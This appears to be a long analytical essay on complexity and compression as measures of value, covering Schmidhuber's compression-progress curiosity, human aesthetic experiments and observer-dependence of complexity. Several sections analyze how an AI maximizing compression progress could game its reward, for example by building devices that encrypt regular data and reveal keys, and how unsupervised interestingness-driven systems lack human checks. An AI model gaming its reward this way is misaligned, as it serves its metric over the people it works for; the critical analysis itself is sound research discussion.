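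*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) presents this reward as the source of curiosity in infants, mathematicians, artists and comedians, and as something engineers can build into machines. Such a machine stores everything it senses and does, and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of that history. Its reward is proportional to the number of bits each new description saves, and a learning algorithm picks the actions likely to bring the most reward.

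### The formula

The reward at step t + 1 is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the history up to step t+1, p(t) and p(t+1) are the agent's compressors before and after the latest improvement, and C is the number of bits a compressor needs to encode the history. The agent has to test both compressors on the same data, because otherwise new data would look like a loss.

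Suppose a robot records once a second whether a lamp is on. After 1,000 seconds it has 1,000 bits. It then detects that the lamp switches every second, with 10 exceptions. Stating the rule takes perhaps 40 bits and locating each exception takes 10, so the history compresses to 140 bits and the robot gets a reward of 860. The next 1,000 seconds follow the same rule, again with 10 exceptions. The robot can encode them in 100 bits from the start, so its compression doesn't improve and it gets no further reward.

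The rewards add up to the number of bits needed to encode the data when they arrive, minus the number needed in the end. For the robot, this is 1,100 − 240 = 860. The total is therefore highest for data that look completely random when they arrive and turn out to be extremely simple.

For a neural network, this total is close to the area under the loss curve that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity, if we ignore the network's size. The encyclopedia of invented insects would therefore score well on this measure too.

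### Curiosity, science, art and jokes

The theory fits science best. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, yet it shortens the description of every recorded fall of an apple. Einstein's theory then saved more bits by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery.

*Driven by Compression Progress* extends the idea to music. Someone choosing a song will avoid one they have just heard ten times in a row, because they have nothing left to learn from it. They will also avoid one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, because they can't find the pattern. The best choice is a song with a new regularity that they can pick up quickly. A joke similarly reveals something that familiar ideas share, so they can be described more briefly together than separately. Schmidhuber also recalls grinning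 in the mirror at each improvement while learning to juggle.

On this account, a dark room and a screen of static are both boring, and both also score low on the measures that peak between order and randomness. But Schmidhuber does not need to specify an ideal mixture of the two, because what is interesting depends on what the observer already knows and can learn. A coin that lands heads 88% of the time soon becomes boring, even though it scores highest on the measure López-Ruiz and colleagues proposed.

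### The noisy-TV problem

Schmidhuber's first curious machines, in 1990, instead earned a reward whenever they predicted their next observation badly, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. This fails if the machine finds a source of noise. A screen of 10,000 pixels, each black or white at random, carries 10,000 unpredictable bits in every frame. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect the full reward from every frame forever, so it has no reason to look away.

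*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze. The researchers had already trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, many of them video games, with surprisingly good results. In the maze, they added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel unpredictably. Agents then took much longer to learn to reach the goal, though some succeeded with more training.

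In a second paper from 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues instead had the agent predict the output of a fixed neural network with random weights that took the current image as input. Since the same image always gives the same output, the agent can learn the right answer for any image it sees often. This method was the first to beat the average human score on the game Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations. A screen that never shows the same image twice could still cause trouble.

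In 1991, Schmidhuber had already proposed the more direct remedy of rewarding improvement instead of error. A second network learned to predict how much the first would change. Static gave the first network wildly varying targets, but these hardly changed it in the long run, so the second network learned to predict no progress from static.

Later methods mostly share the idea that an object loses its interest once nobody can learn more from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, review several of them:

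- Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs.
- Learning progress measures improvement on a chosen task.
- Disagreement trains several models and sends the agent where their predictions differ. On static, they should all end up making the same vague guess.
- The OMNI framework asks a language model which tasks a person would find worth learning.

A language model might reject static because it has learned human judgments about what is worthwhile, but the formula was supposed to work without them.

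An agent rewarded for compression progress does avoid the static, provided that it counts the size of its compressor. A large neural network can memorize old frames of noise, so its error on those frames falls as it retrains on them. But the memorized pixels become part of the network, and a full description of the history has to include them, so no bits are saved. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that ordinary learning progress does not count the size of the model. An agent rewarded for that could still earn a reward by memorizing noise.

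### What Schmidhuber proposed in 2009

In 2009 Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber recommended steady improvement in compressing sensory data as the "best and most moral utility function" that an AI could have. In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky describes it as a proposal for the "one true utility function". Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* gives a milder account, in which Schmidhuber suggested only that people program AIs to maximize these gains.

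Schmidhuber's own papers don't use such moral language. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists his talk as "Compression progress: The algorithmic principle behind curiosity and creativity". In the paper behind the talk, he writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he recommends curiosity because a better understanding of the past helps an agent plan. He keeps external rewards, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, separate from the curiosity reward, and explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful.

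But other passages come closer to what Yudkowsky reports. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) presents its principles as describing how intelligent agents work or ought to work. The 2008 paper defines "optimal pure curiosity behavior" as the behavior that maximizes the expected sum of future curiosity rewards when there are no other rewards. Schmidhuber therefore precisely defined the case of an AI whose only goal is compression progress. It is less clear whether Schmidhuber called that goal moral, and Yudkowsky is the only source for the word.

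### A million zeros and a key

During the questions after the talk, Yudkowsky suggested that instead of doing art and science, an AI with this goal would build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of data and later reveals the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the output of a good cipher looks random, so the agent has to store all million bits. Once the device reveals the key, an agent that knows how the cipher works can replace the stream with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros with that key. The key takes 256 bits and the rest of the instruction perhaps 44.

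| Stage | Bits needed for the stream and key |
|---|---|
| After the scrambled stream arrives | 1,000,000 |
| After the key arrives, before the agent uses it | 1,000,256 |
| After the agent uses the key | 300 |

The reward is 999,956 bits. In the first round, the agent may also have to store a description of the cipher, which might take a few thousand bits and reduce the reward by less than 1%. The device then picks a new key and starts again. Yudkowsky has the device generate its secrets internally because a key chosen by the agent would already be in the agent's stored history.

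Assuming that the compressor never makes data longer, the total reward can't exceed the number of raw bits from the agent's sensors. The device turns 99.97% of those bits into progress, so hardly anything could score higher. Schmidhuber estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could store a lifetime of sensory input at 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, each round would take about ten seconds. A camera pointed at ordinary scenes would earn far less per bit, since less than 1% of the information in the small images that Finzi and colleagues studied was learnable structure.

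The agent could raise its score further by adding sensors and building more devices. It would not need anyone to write songs or do experiments, and people who did would be competing with the devices for its sensors. The same device would be useless to an agent rewarded for how well it compresses its data rather than for improving, but that agent could score well by sitting in the dark, where its data would be easy to compress.

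The example also counts against the theory as an account of human interest. The first key might be a pleasant surprise, but most people would be bored by the tenth, even though each key saves as many bits as the one before. Perhaps a machine could feel real joy every time. The device would then resemble hedonium, but its value would lie in the joy, and saving bits would matter only as a way to cause it.

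### Whether the compressor really improves

Yudkowsky's accounts don't include Schmidhuber's reply, but the formula suggests a possible one. The formula rewards changes in the compressor. After a few rounds, the agent may have a compressor that automatically tries each new key on earlier streams. When the next key arrives, this compressor can shrink the stream without changing. The formula compares the old and new compressors on the same data, including the key, so the reward is zero.

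Schaul, Pape, Schmidhuber and colleagues divide compression progress into a part that depends on the data and a part that depends on the learner. A designer could try to reward only the second part.

This defense needs a clear distinction between the compressor and the facts it has stored, which the theory doesn't provide. In the simplest version of Schmidhuber's formula, C is the length of a program that reproduces the history, and that program has to change to use the key. A strict distinction would also remove the reward for much ordinary science. An astronomer who calculates a new comet's orbit by a standard method can replace a long list of positions with a few numbers, but would earn nothing because the method stays the same. Even if only new methods earn a reward, the device can change its cipher each round so that the agent always has a new one to learn.

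### Pseudorandom numbers and the price of computing

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009. An agent first stores a long sequence from a pseudorandom generator in full, then looks up the short seed that produced it and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's code. Lengthening the seed and sequence can make the reward arbitrarily large, though the result would be "very uninteresting to most people".

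Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts computing time. If computing time doesn't count, the agent doesn't need to be told the seed, because a short program can try every possible seed until one reproduces the beginning of the sequence. The sequence is therefore compressible to a few hundred bits before anyone reveals the seed.

Schmidhuber also considers a version of C that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that saving one bit counts as much as halving the time. Trying all 256-bit seeds takes about 256 × 2²⁵⁶ steps, which adds 264 bits. Storing the seed takes 256 bits, so learning it saves only about 8. The table leaves out small terms that are the same before and after.

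| How the agent counts | Bits before it learns the seed | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time is free | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Running time counts logarithmically | 264 | 256 | 8 |
| Only programs it can actually run count | 1,000,000 | 256 | 999,744 |

Only the last row applies to real machines. A computer that tested a billion billion seeds per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Schmidhuber intended the theory for agents with limited computing power, and it works only for such agents, because one that could find every pattern at once would have no progress left to make. The same limits on computing power allow the agent to gain reward from the device.

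Looks proposes weighting the data so that progress on books or human faces counts and progress on pseudorandom sequences does not. Looks thinks even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of human bodily experience. Weighting would probably stop the device, and it seems closer to what people care about. But someone would have to assign a weight to every kind of data, and these weights would decide most of what the agent does.

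### Interestingness as expected progress

Under the original reward, an agent can measure progress only after doing the work, but a system that generates its own training data has to decide in advance what is worth studying. Herrmann and Schmidhuber address this practical problem. A conference version, Schmidhuber and Herrmann's *Position*, therefore defines interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement".

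To study when such predictions are possible, they plot the length of the shortest known description of an object against the computing time spent on it. The curve drops whenever more computing uncovers a shorter description, and stays flat in between. They then ask how likely another drop is, given the curve so far.

Their main theorem is that the answer depends mostly on how recent the last drop was. If m is the point where it happened and t is how far the search has gone since, the probability of another drop is roughly

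2^(−(t − m))

Both t and m are measured in bits of model complexity, which correspond to running times on the busy beaver scale. Each further bit without a drop halves the chance of another drop, so after 20 bits the chance is around one in a million. These figures are rough, because the theorem allows an error factor that can grow as a power of the object's length. The size and number of earlier drops hardly affect this chance, whereas many practical methods rely mainly on the size of recent progress.

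The theorem also requires an assumption about where objects come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare a monkey that types objects directly with one that types programs that output objects. The halving rule holds for both, but expected progress is much greater with programs, about 250,000 times greater if the best description so far is 1,000 bits longer than the point the search has reached. If long running times also make an object less likely, almost no further progress is expected.

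Experiments tested the idea on three simple systems that can each carry out any computation: tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters; the cellular automaton rule 110; and a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Every program up to a certain length ran for up to 100,000 steps, about 120 million programs for tag systems, 34 million for rule 110 and 2.3 billion for Brainfuck. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank toward zero as the time since the last drop increased. Penalizing long running times made less difference than the theorem had suggested. The results support the halving trend at running times a real computer can manage, but only for the outputs of very short programs.

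### A heuristic with no human check

Herrmann and Schmidhuber call interestingness a heuristic for learning and do not claim that a world with more of it is better. The heuristic seems sensible. A student who has just had an insight about a problem has some reason to keep working on it, and one who has been stuck for a year may do better to try another problem.

But they do want machines to use it without supervision. An earlier version of the argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Position* (2026), calls for systems that no longer rely on people to filter or create their data. A system that generates its own data and keeps whatever seems likely to yield the most progress would be close to the maximizer Yudkowsky described, even if its designers wanted it only to become more capable.

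The theorem doesn't rule out the encrypting device. On the busy beaver scale, trying every 256-bit key is a quick calculation, so the scrambled zeros are compressible almost from the start and the key adds nothing. This assumes that running time doesn't matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think well-designed systems will stay close to the theoretical limits, but good ciphers are useful because no practical system can do so on encrypted data.

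For a system with realistic limits, the new definition may even favor the device. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that an object is most interesting when it fits with what the system has already learned, for example by allowing a shorter description of old data. A 256-bit key that unlocks a million stored bits is an extreme example. Before the first key arrives, the rule about recent progress helps a little, because a stream that has long resisted compression looks unpromising. Once the key arrives, the device has just produced a breakthrough, so under the rule the system should stay with it.

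They also consider the objection that their analysis ignores content. They answer that an experienced system can learn which kinds of objects tend to yield progress and adjust its expectations. This would help the system tell a promising proof from a random string, but it would not turn the system away from the device, because a system that has seen a thousand keys arrive on schedule should be almost certain that the next one will come too. Looks's weights could exclude the device because they express how much each kind of data matters, which even accurate expectations about progress do not.

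## Comparing formulas with human judgments of beauty and interest

Schmidhuber's account of curiosity is also an account of beauty, and researchers have been comparing formulas for beauty with people's reactions for about ninety years. They can show someone a picture, ask how much the person likes it and compare the answer with a calculated score. Nobody can test a formula for the worth of a genome or a civilization this directly. Advocates of complexity also take many of their examples from the arts, so their formulas ought to match people's judgments of beauty fairly well.

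### Birkhoff's polygons

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff published *Aesthetic Measure*, a book that proposed a formula for beauty:

M = O / C

O is the object's order and C its complexity. According to Douchová's *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (2015), Birkhoff thought that complex objects take more effort to perceive and that noticing their order rewards the effort. M is therefore something like reward per unit of effort. Birkhoff wrote separate scoring rules for polygons, vases, melodies and other classes of object.

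For a polygon, C is the number of straight lines on which its sides lie, and O is V + E + R + HV − F. The table gives scores for an upright square and a triangle with a horizontal base, three unequal sides and no right angle.

| Term | What it measures | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Mirror symmetry between left and right (0 or 1) | 1 | 0 |
| E | Visual balance (−1 to 1) | 1 | 1 |
| R | Symmetry under rotation (0 to 3) | 2 | 0 |
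| HV | Fit with a grid, ideally of horizontal and vertical lines (0 to 2) | 2 | 0 |
| F | Penalty for flaws (0 to 2) | 0 | 2 |
| O | V + E + R + HV − F | 6 | −1 |
| C | Number of lines | 4 | 3 |
| M | O / C | 1.5 | −0.33 |

The triangle gets the full penalty because it has no symmetry and its sides run in too many directions. A six-pointed star has an order of 6, the same as the square, but its sides lie on six lines, so it scores only 1.

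No polygon scores higher than the square. Order cannot exceed 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 1.4. Triangles score at most 7/6, and the best of the other four-line shapes, a rectangle, scores 1.25. The formula favors the simplest orderly shape because order has an upper limit and complexity does not. The outline of a cathedral's floor plan, with 200 lines, could score no more than 0.035. An agent that maximized M would draw upright squares. Birkhoff noticed that the square scored highest, but warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far".

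### How well the formula predicts preferences

Psychologists began testing Birkhoff's formula in the 1930s by asking volunteers which polygons and other objects they preferred. According to Douchová, the results did not support it. Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed the research in 1968, noted that the experiments measured people's preferences, while Birkhoff wanted to measure formal qualities of the object. That may excuse some of the failures, but Birkhoff had also checked the formula against his own reactions.

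Hübner and Ufken (2023), in *On the beauty of vases*, asked 60 people to rate 25 vase outlines that differed in width and curvature. The correlation between Birkhoff's measure and the average ratings was 0.20, which could easily have been chance. The measure gave the 25 vases only two different scores, because it counts only exact proportions such as 1:1 and 1:2. An extended version that gives partial credit for near misses explained 23% of the variation in the ratings.

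Differences in taste don't explain the formula's failure, since one person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the average of everyone else's. A statistical model using only width and curvature explained 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but Hübner and Ufken fitted it to those same 25 vases, so it might do worse on others. The four vases with the narrowest necks, relative to their widest part, got the lowest ratings. Hübner and Ufken remark that the narrowest looks fragile and has room for only one flower. Birkhoff had deliberately left usefulness out of the formula.

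### Multiplying order by complexity

The psychologist Hans Eysenck compared Birkhoff's scores with people's ratings and found that both order and complexity made shapes more beautiful, as *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity* recounts. Eysenck therefore proposed multiplying them:

M = O × C

Under Birkhoff's polygon rules, the star now scores 36 and the square 24. A later experiment also suggests that dividing by complexity was a mistake. In *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015), people found polygons more attractive if they had more dents, even when the perimeter stayed the same.

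But the product has a degenerate maximum too. A regular polygon with 1,000 sides looks like a circle. It earns 5 points for symmetry and balance and loses at most 2 for flaws, so its order is at least 3 and its score is at least 3,000. A polygon with a million sides would look the same and score at least 3 million. An agent could keep raising the score by adding sides for as long as it could draw them.

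The French information theorist Abraham Moles also multiplied order by complexity, but he measured order by redundancy and complexity by entropy. If entropy is h, on a scale from 0 to 1, then redundancy is 1 − h and the score is h(1 − h). This is largest when h is 1/2, so the coin that lands heads about 89% of the time again scores highest.

### Berlyne's inverted U

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed a curve instead of a ratio or a product. In Berlyne's theory, complexity, novelty and surprise all raise arousal, meaning how stimulated a person feels. Moderate arousal is pleasant, but too much is unpleasant. Liking therefore rises with complexity, peaks and then falls, like an upside-down U. Berlyne took the shape from a curve the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt drew in the nineteenth century.

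Berlyne also explained why the peak can move. Repetition makes something easier to take in, which increases liking, but also makes it more tedious, which reduces it. People may therefore like a difficult piece of music more after hearing it several times, while a simple tune soon becomes annoying.

Several experiments have found the predicted curve. *Gaussian Curvature Entropy for Curved Surface Shape Generation* cites one by Harry Munsinger and colleagues, in which people preferred shapes with a moderate number of corners. *AffectCity* (2026), a study of building facades, cites evidence that arousal rises steadily with an image's complexity, while pleasantness tends to peak at moderate complexity. A complexity measure could therefore predict how stimulating a picture is without predicting how much people enjoy it.

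Other experiments have found different patterns. In *Perceptual Balance, Stability, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, 52 people rated pictures of several kinds, and their liking rose with complexity (a correlation of 0.81). *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* cites some studies in which liking rose with complexity, some in which it fell and others in which it peaked at intermediate complexity. The results differ partly because "complexity" covers several things. *Swipes and Saves* describes research that separated the number and variety of elements, their arrangement and their asymmetry, and found that the three affected beauty differently.

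Berlyne's theory can fit most of these results, since a rising line could be the left side of the curve and a falling line the right side. But the theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict where the peak will be. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty* makes this criticism and adds that the curve may become much straighter once researchers account for how familiar each image is.

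### Two groups behind one curve

An average curve can also have a peak that few individuals share. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, had 30 people rate 144 gray patterns of circles, squares, triangles or hexagons, first for how much they liked each one and then for how complex it looked. Average liking formed an inverted U as complexity increased. But when a computer grouped the participants by their ratings, it put 20 who liked simple patterns more in one group and 10 who liked complex ones more in the other.

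The following invented ratings show how this can happen.

| | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people who prefer simple patterns | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 people who prefer complex patterns | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of all 30 | 5.3 | 6 | 3.7 |

In the example, the medium pattern has the highest average rating, although nobody likes it best. Someone choosing one pattern for everyone by average rating would pick it, with a rating of 6. If each group got its favorite instead, everyone's rating would be 7.

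Güçlütürk and colleagues also recorded the size of each compressed image file, a common stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. File size was a very good measure of how complex people thought the patterns were, with a correlation of 0.95, but people differed on whether the patterns with larger files were better.

The division into two groups is not universal either. *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* describes a later experiment with fractal-like images, in which the psychologist Branka Spehar and colleagues found four groups. One group preferred simple images, one preferred complex images, one preferred images of intermediate complexity, and one had no clear preference.

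Mather, Aleem and colleagues (2023), in *Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity*, tested both Birkhoff's and Berlyne's ideas by varying symmetry and complexity together. They created images at seven levels of each and showed five sets of all 49 combinations to 106 people. The images that people liked most tended to be highly symmetrical and moderately complex, much as in earlier research. People disagreed more about what they disliked. Some most disliked low symmetry and others high symmetry, and they were similarly divided over complexity. About two-thirds of the participants belonged to one of two groups with opposing tastes, though people with more exposure to art were less likely to belong to either. Birkhoff's formula implies that people should most dislike images with low symmetry and high complexity, but none of the eight people whose individual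 results the paper presents did.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference for Images*, Spehar and Wilde (2026) found similar disagreement in a larger sample of 89 students, who rated artificial images that varied in their balance of coarse and fine detail. On a seven-point scale, average liking was 2.95 for the images with the most fine detail, rose to 3.49 as the images became simpler and then leveled off. But 53 students tended to prefer simpler images, while 36 tended to prefer more complex ones.

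The kind of image and its level of detail explained 54.5% of the variation in how complex the students found the images, but only 4.6% of the variation in how much they liked them. All the images were abstract patterns, so the students' tastes in paintings or landscapes might differ. But abstract patterns should suit a formal measure particularly well, because they have no story or subject to distract viewers from their structure.

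In *Less is more*, Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) tested whether people like images that take the brain less energy to process. They ran 4,914 photographs of real objects and scenes through a neural network trained to recognize both, counted how many of its artificial neurons became active, and compared the counts with ratings from 1,118 people. Photographs that activated more neurons were slightly less popular, with a correlation of −0.16. When each layer of the network was given its own weight, the counts explained 13% of the variation in the ratings. In brain scans of four people, the strongest correlation between activity in any visual area and the ratings was about −0.10.

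These relationships are weak, though with so many photographs they are unlikely to be due to chance. They also don't make low effort a good thing to maximize, since a blank white room takes almost no effort to look at. Tang and colleagues accept that such a room gives no pleasure and, following Berlyne, suggest that tedium is the reason, but they did not measure tedium.

### The best level depends on the viewer

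If liking peaks at a middle level of complexity, more complexity is better only up to that peak. The peak also varies between people and can move as a person becomes familiar with a piece of music or a style of painting. A formula based only on the object therefore can't specify the best level. It has to include the person and what they have already seen or heard, as Schmidhuber's theory also implies.

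Experiments in which people preferred complex images tested only a limited range of complexity, so they don't show that complexity should be maximized. The ten people in the study by Güçlütürk and colleagues preferred the more complex patterns in a set made from neat geometric shapes. The most complex image of the same size would be random static, and nothing in the results suggests that they would have liked it best.

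Complexity remains relevant to art despite the mixed results. A designer who knows an audience can learn a lot from how it responds to simple and complex patterns. But the designer is then using complexity to please people, and will stop adding it when they stop enjoying it.

### Whether beauty is the right comparison

An advocate of complexity could reply that none of this matters, because an axiology is about what is good, not what people enjoy looking at. Most people would agree that a rare beetle can be worth protecting even if visitors find it ugly. Beauty also doesn't guarantee goodness. Brown and Ventura, in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, consider using logical depth and sophistication to help judge ethical systems for machines, but say there is "no value in a beautiful argument that creates a monstrous conclusion". They think judging an ethical system also requires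 looking at the outcomes of its decisions.

The reply is right that ratings of vases can't refute an ethical theory. But a proponent who accepts the reply can no longer count people's enjoyment of symphonies and novels as evidence for the formula. The proponent then needs some other reason to think that a deep symphony nobody enjoys is better than a shallow song many people love.

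## Checking whether the score depends on the observer

Most of the definitions leave the user to choose at least one thing: the reference machine, the coarse-graining, or the ensemble, which is the set of alternatives that might have occurred instead of the object. These choices can change the score, but advocates of a complexity axiology usually hope for a number that a human, a robot and an alien would all calculate in the same way. A formula for what people enjoy, by contrast, has to take account of the person.

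### The reference machine

According to the invariance theorem, the choice of machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a constant. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

This is because anyone can run V's programs on U by putting an interpreter in front of them, and the interpreter is the same length whatever the program prints. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that complexities measured on reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined in practice. They roughly estimate the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of interpreters on old 8-bit computers.

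But the theorem doesn't require c to be small. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller modifies an ordinary universal machine so that the one-bit program 0 prints a particular string of a million coin flips. If a program starts with 1, the new machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit, but the coin flips now have a complexity of 1 bit instead of about a million.

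The same trick works for any string. Suppose one world contains only the record of those coin flips and another contains only a novel that compresses to 500,000 bits. The coin flips score 500,000 bits higher than the novel on the ordinary machine, but 500,000 bits lower on Müller's machine.

Mathematicians can often ignore the constant because they study strings that grow without limit, and a fixed number of bits eventually becomes negligible. But actual worlds have fixed sizes, so the constant can change which of two worlds scores higher. If two machines' scores for any string differ by at most c, the machines are guaranteed to rank two worlds the same way only if the worlds' scores on one machine are more than 2c apart. If c is 100,000 bits, both machines would score a long novel as more complex than a short story, but they might rank two novels of similar length differently.

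Logical depth can shift even more. The table of puzzle answers is about 10²¹ steps deep on an ordinary machine that does one step at a time. On a machine with the table built in, a one-bit program prints it in the trillion or so steps needed to write the answers down, so its depth falls to about a billionth of what it was. Another machine could wait 10²¹ steps before printing Müller's coin flips. The coin flips would then be as deep as the table was on the ordinary machine, by the simple definition of depth that Vidal and Delahaye use, which is the running time of the shortest program. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, because it limits changes in program length, not running time.

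### What the observer already knows

Giving an observer extra information has much the same effect as changing the machine. Without extra information, sophistication nearly equals logical depth on the busy beaver scale. Bédard (2020) proves in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* that the two can diverge once the observer can consult another string, and that the gap depends on how much this string helps to determine which programs eventually stop.

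The clearest example is an antistochastic string. Suppose one is a million bits long and has a Kolmogorov complexity of 800,000 bits. Each half on its own is like coin flips, with a depth and sophistication near zero. But for an observer who has the first half, the second half has a rescaled depth of about 800,000 bits and a sophistication of about 300,000. Information can also make a string simpler. An observer who knows which programs of up to 800,000 bits halt would need only a very short hint to produce the whole string.

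Nobody could build such a string, but the encrypted library is a practical example of a similar effect, because its text is deep only for someone who has the key. *Relativized depth* (2021) defines a sequence's depth relative to a particular source of information.

### Two kinds of argon

Entropy and negentropy depend on the observer through the coarse-graining. Suppose a box has one mole of gas in each half, at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes the partition. If the gases are different, each expands to twice its volume and the total entropy rises by

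ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K

where R is the gas constant, 8.31 J/K per mole. If both halves contain the same gas, the entropy doesn't rise at all. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the increase is the same however similar the two gases are, yet vanishes when they are identical.

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can yet tell apart. The only difference is that one kind dissolves in an undiscovered element, which Jaynes calls Whifnium. If the two kinds mix, a chemist today will say that the entropy has stayed the same, while a chemist in the next century will say that it has risen by 11.5 J/K, even if every atom follows the same path. Using a piston of Whifnium and another of a second new element that lets only the other kind through, the later chemist can get about 3,500 joules of work from the mixing at room temperature,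 enough to lift a person five meters.

Jaynes concludes that neither chemist is wrong. Energy is a property of the exact arrangement of the atoms, but entropy is a property of the class of arrangements that fit the quantities an experimenter has chosen to measure and control. The two chemists put the same arrangement into different classes. Jaynes doesn't think this makes entropy a matter of opinion, and points out that the number of fish someone can catch also depends on what they know about fish. A third chemist might discover that one of the two kinds of argon is a mixture, and such discoveries could continue without end.

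This is awkward for anyone who wants to maximize negentropy. Before the gases mix, the later chemist counts 11.5 J/K of negentropy in the box that today's chemist doesn't. That is about 200 billion times as much as a million novels could contribute. An agent that followed Freitas's rule would guard the partition if it used the later chemist's description, but would have no reason to if it used today's.

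Quantum mechanics complicates the example. *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (2020) finds that even an observer who can't measure the difference between two gases can typically get more work from mixing them than from mixing identical gases. In the limit corresponding to an ordinary ideal gas, this observer can get as much work as an informed one. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of research on identical particles, explains that the quantum rules for combining such particles affect how many states are available. Today's chemist might therefore do better than Jaynes assumed, given enough control over the gas, but the calculation still starts from a list of what each observer can control.

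### Which regularities matter

Effective complexity counts only an object's regularities, and the philosopher James McAllister argues that these depend on what investigators care about. Suppose a weather station has recorded the temperature every hour for a century. An electricity company might care only about the daily and yearly cycles, which take perhaps 200 bits to describe, and treat everything else as noise. A climate scientist might also want to describe the slow warming and the cooling after volcanic eruptions, which could take 2,000 bits. The same record then has two scores, and neither the company nor the scientist has made a mistake.

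McAllister thinks that the effective complexity of a string with no physical meaning also depends on the rule for picking out regularities. It can be close to zero, equal to the string's Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary. The catch-all model makes it close to zero, and the conditions that Gell-Mann and Lloyd allow users to add can make it arbitrary. Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, respond to McAllister's criticism, which they trace to the fact that an object has no unique set of relevant regularities. A defender can reasonably say that the score becomes definite once the investigators state their purpose. That is enough for a scientist who has a purpose, but an axiology is supposed to help people decide which purposes are worth having.

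### One object and many alternatives

Shannon's entropy describes a source of messages, not a single message. *Information, learning and falsification* points out that a single string therefore has many possible entropy values, depending on the ensemble someone constructs around it. The first 1,000 digits of π are an example.

| What the digits might have been instead | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
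| Any 1,000 digits, all equally likely | 3,322 |
| Any 1,000 consecutive digits that start within the first million digits of π | 20 |
| Nothing, because the observer knows that they are the first 1,000 digits of π | 0 |

The digits look random by every statistical test, as *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) notes, so someone who doesn't recognize them would naturally choose the first row. For the last row, *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) points out that the uncertainty disappears only for someone who knows where the digits came from.

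A world's history happens only once, so anyone who scores it with a probability-based formula, such as the one López-Ruiz and colleagues proposed, has to say what else might have happened and how likely it was. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem because, as Aaronson explains, it gives an individual object a kind of entropy without reference to any ensemble. But the user has to choose a reference machine instead.

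### Whether physics can make the choices

Müller hoped to show mathematically that some machines are more natural than others, but his approach failed. He considered how often each universal machine would turn up if the machines simulated one another at random. Unnatural machines ought to be rare, because the modified machine needs one bit to simulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the modified one. But Müller proved that the frequencies never stabilize, because the process can drift forever through machines that mostly simulate slightly altered copies of themselves.

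Müller also doubts that any other method could remove the dependence completely, because people can always encode the same objects in different ways. For example, a description of a gas can list the positions of its particles before or after their velocities. One could allow only machines that a trusted machine can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine.

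Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, make a better case by requiring that the machine be physically realistic. They imagine a microscopic control head moving along a tape, which is too small to hold a million coin flips, and this rules out Müller's modified machine. They also propose a natural grain, where the probability of each future coarse state depends only on the present one. They acknowledge that the argument about machines is not yet rigorous, and that nobody knows in general which grains have this property even approximately.

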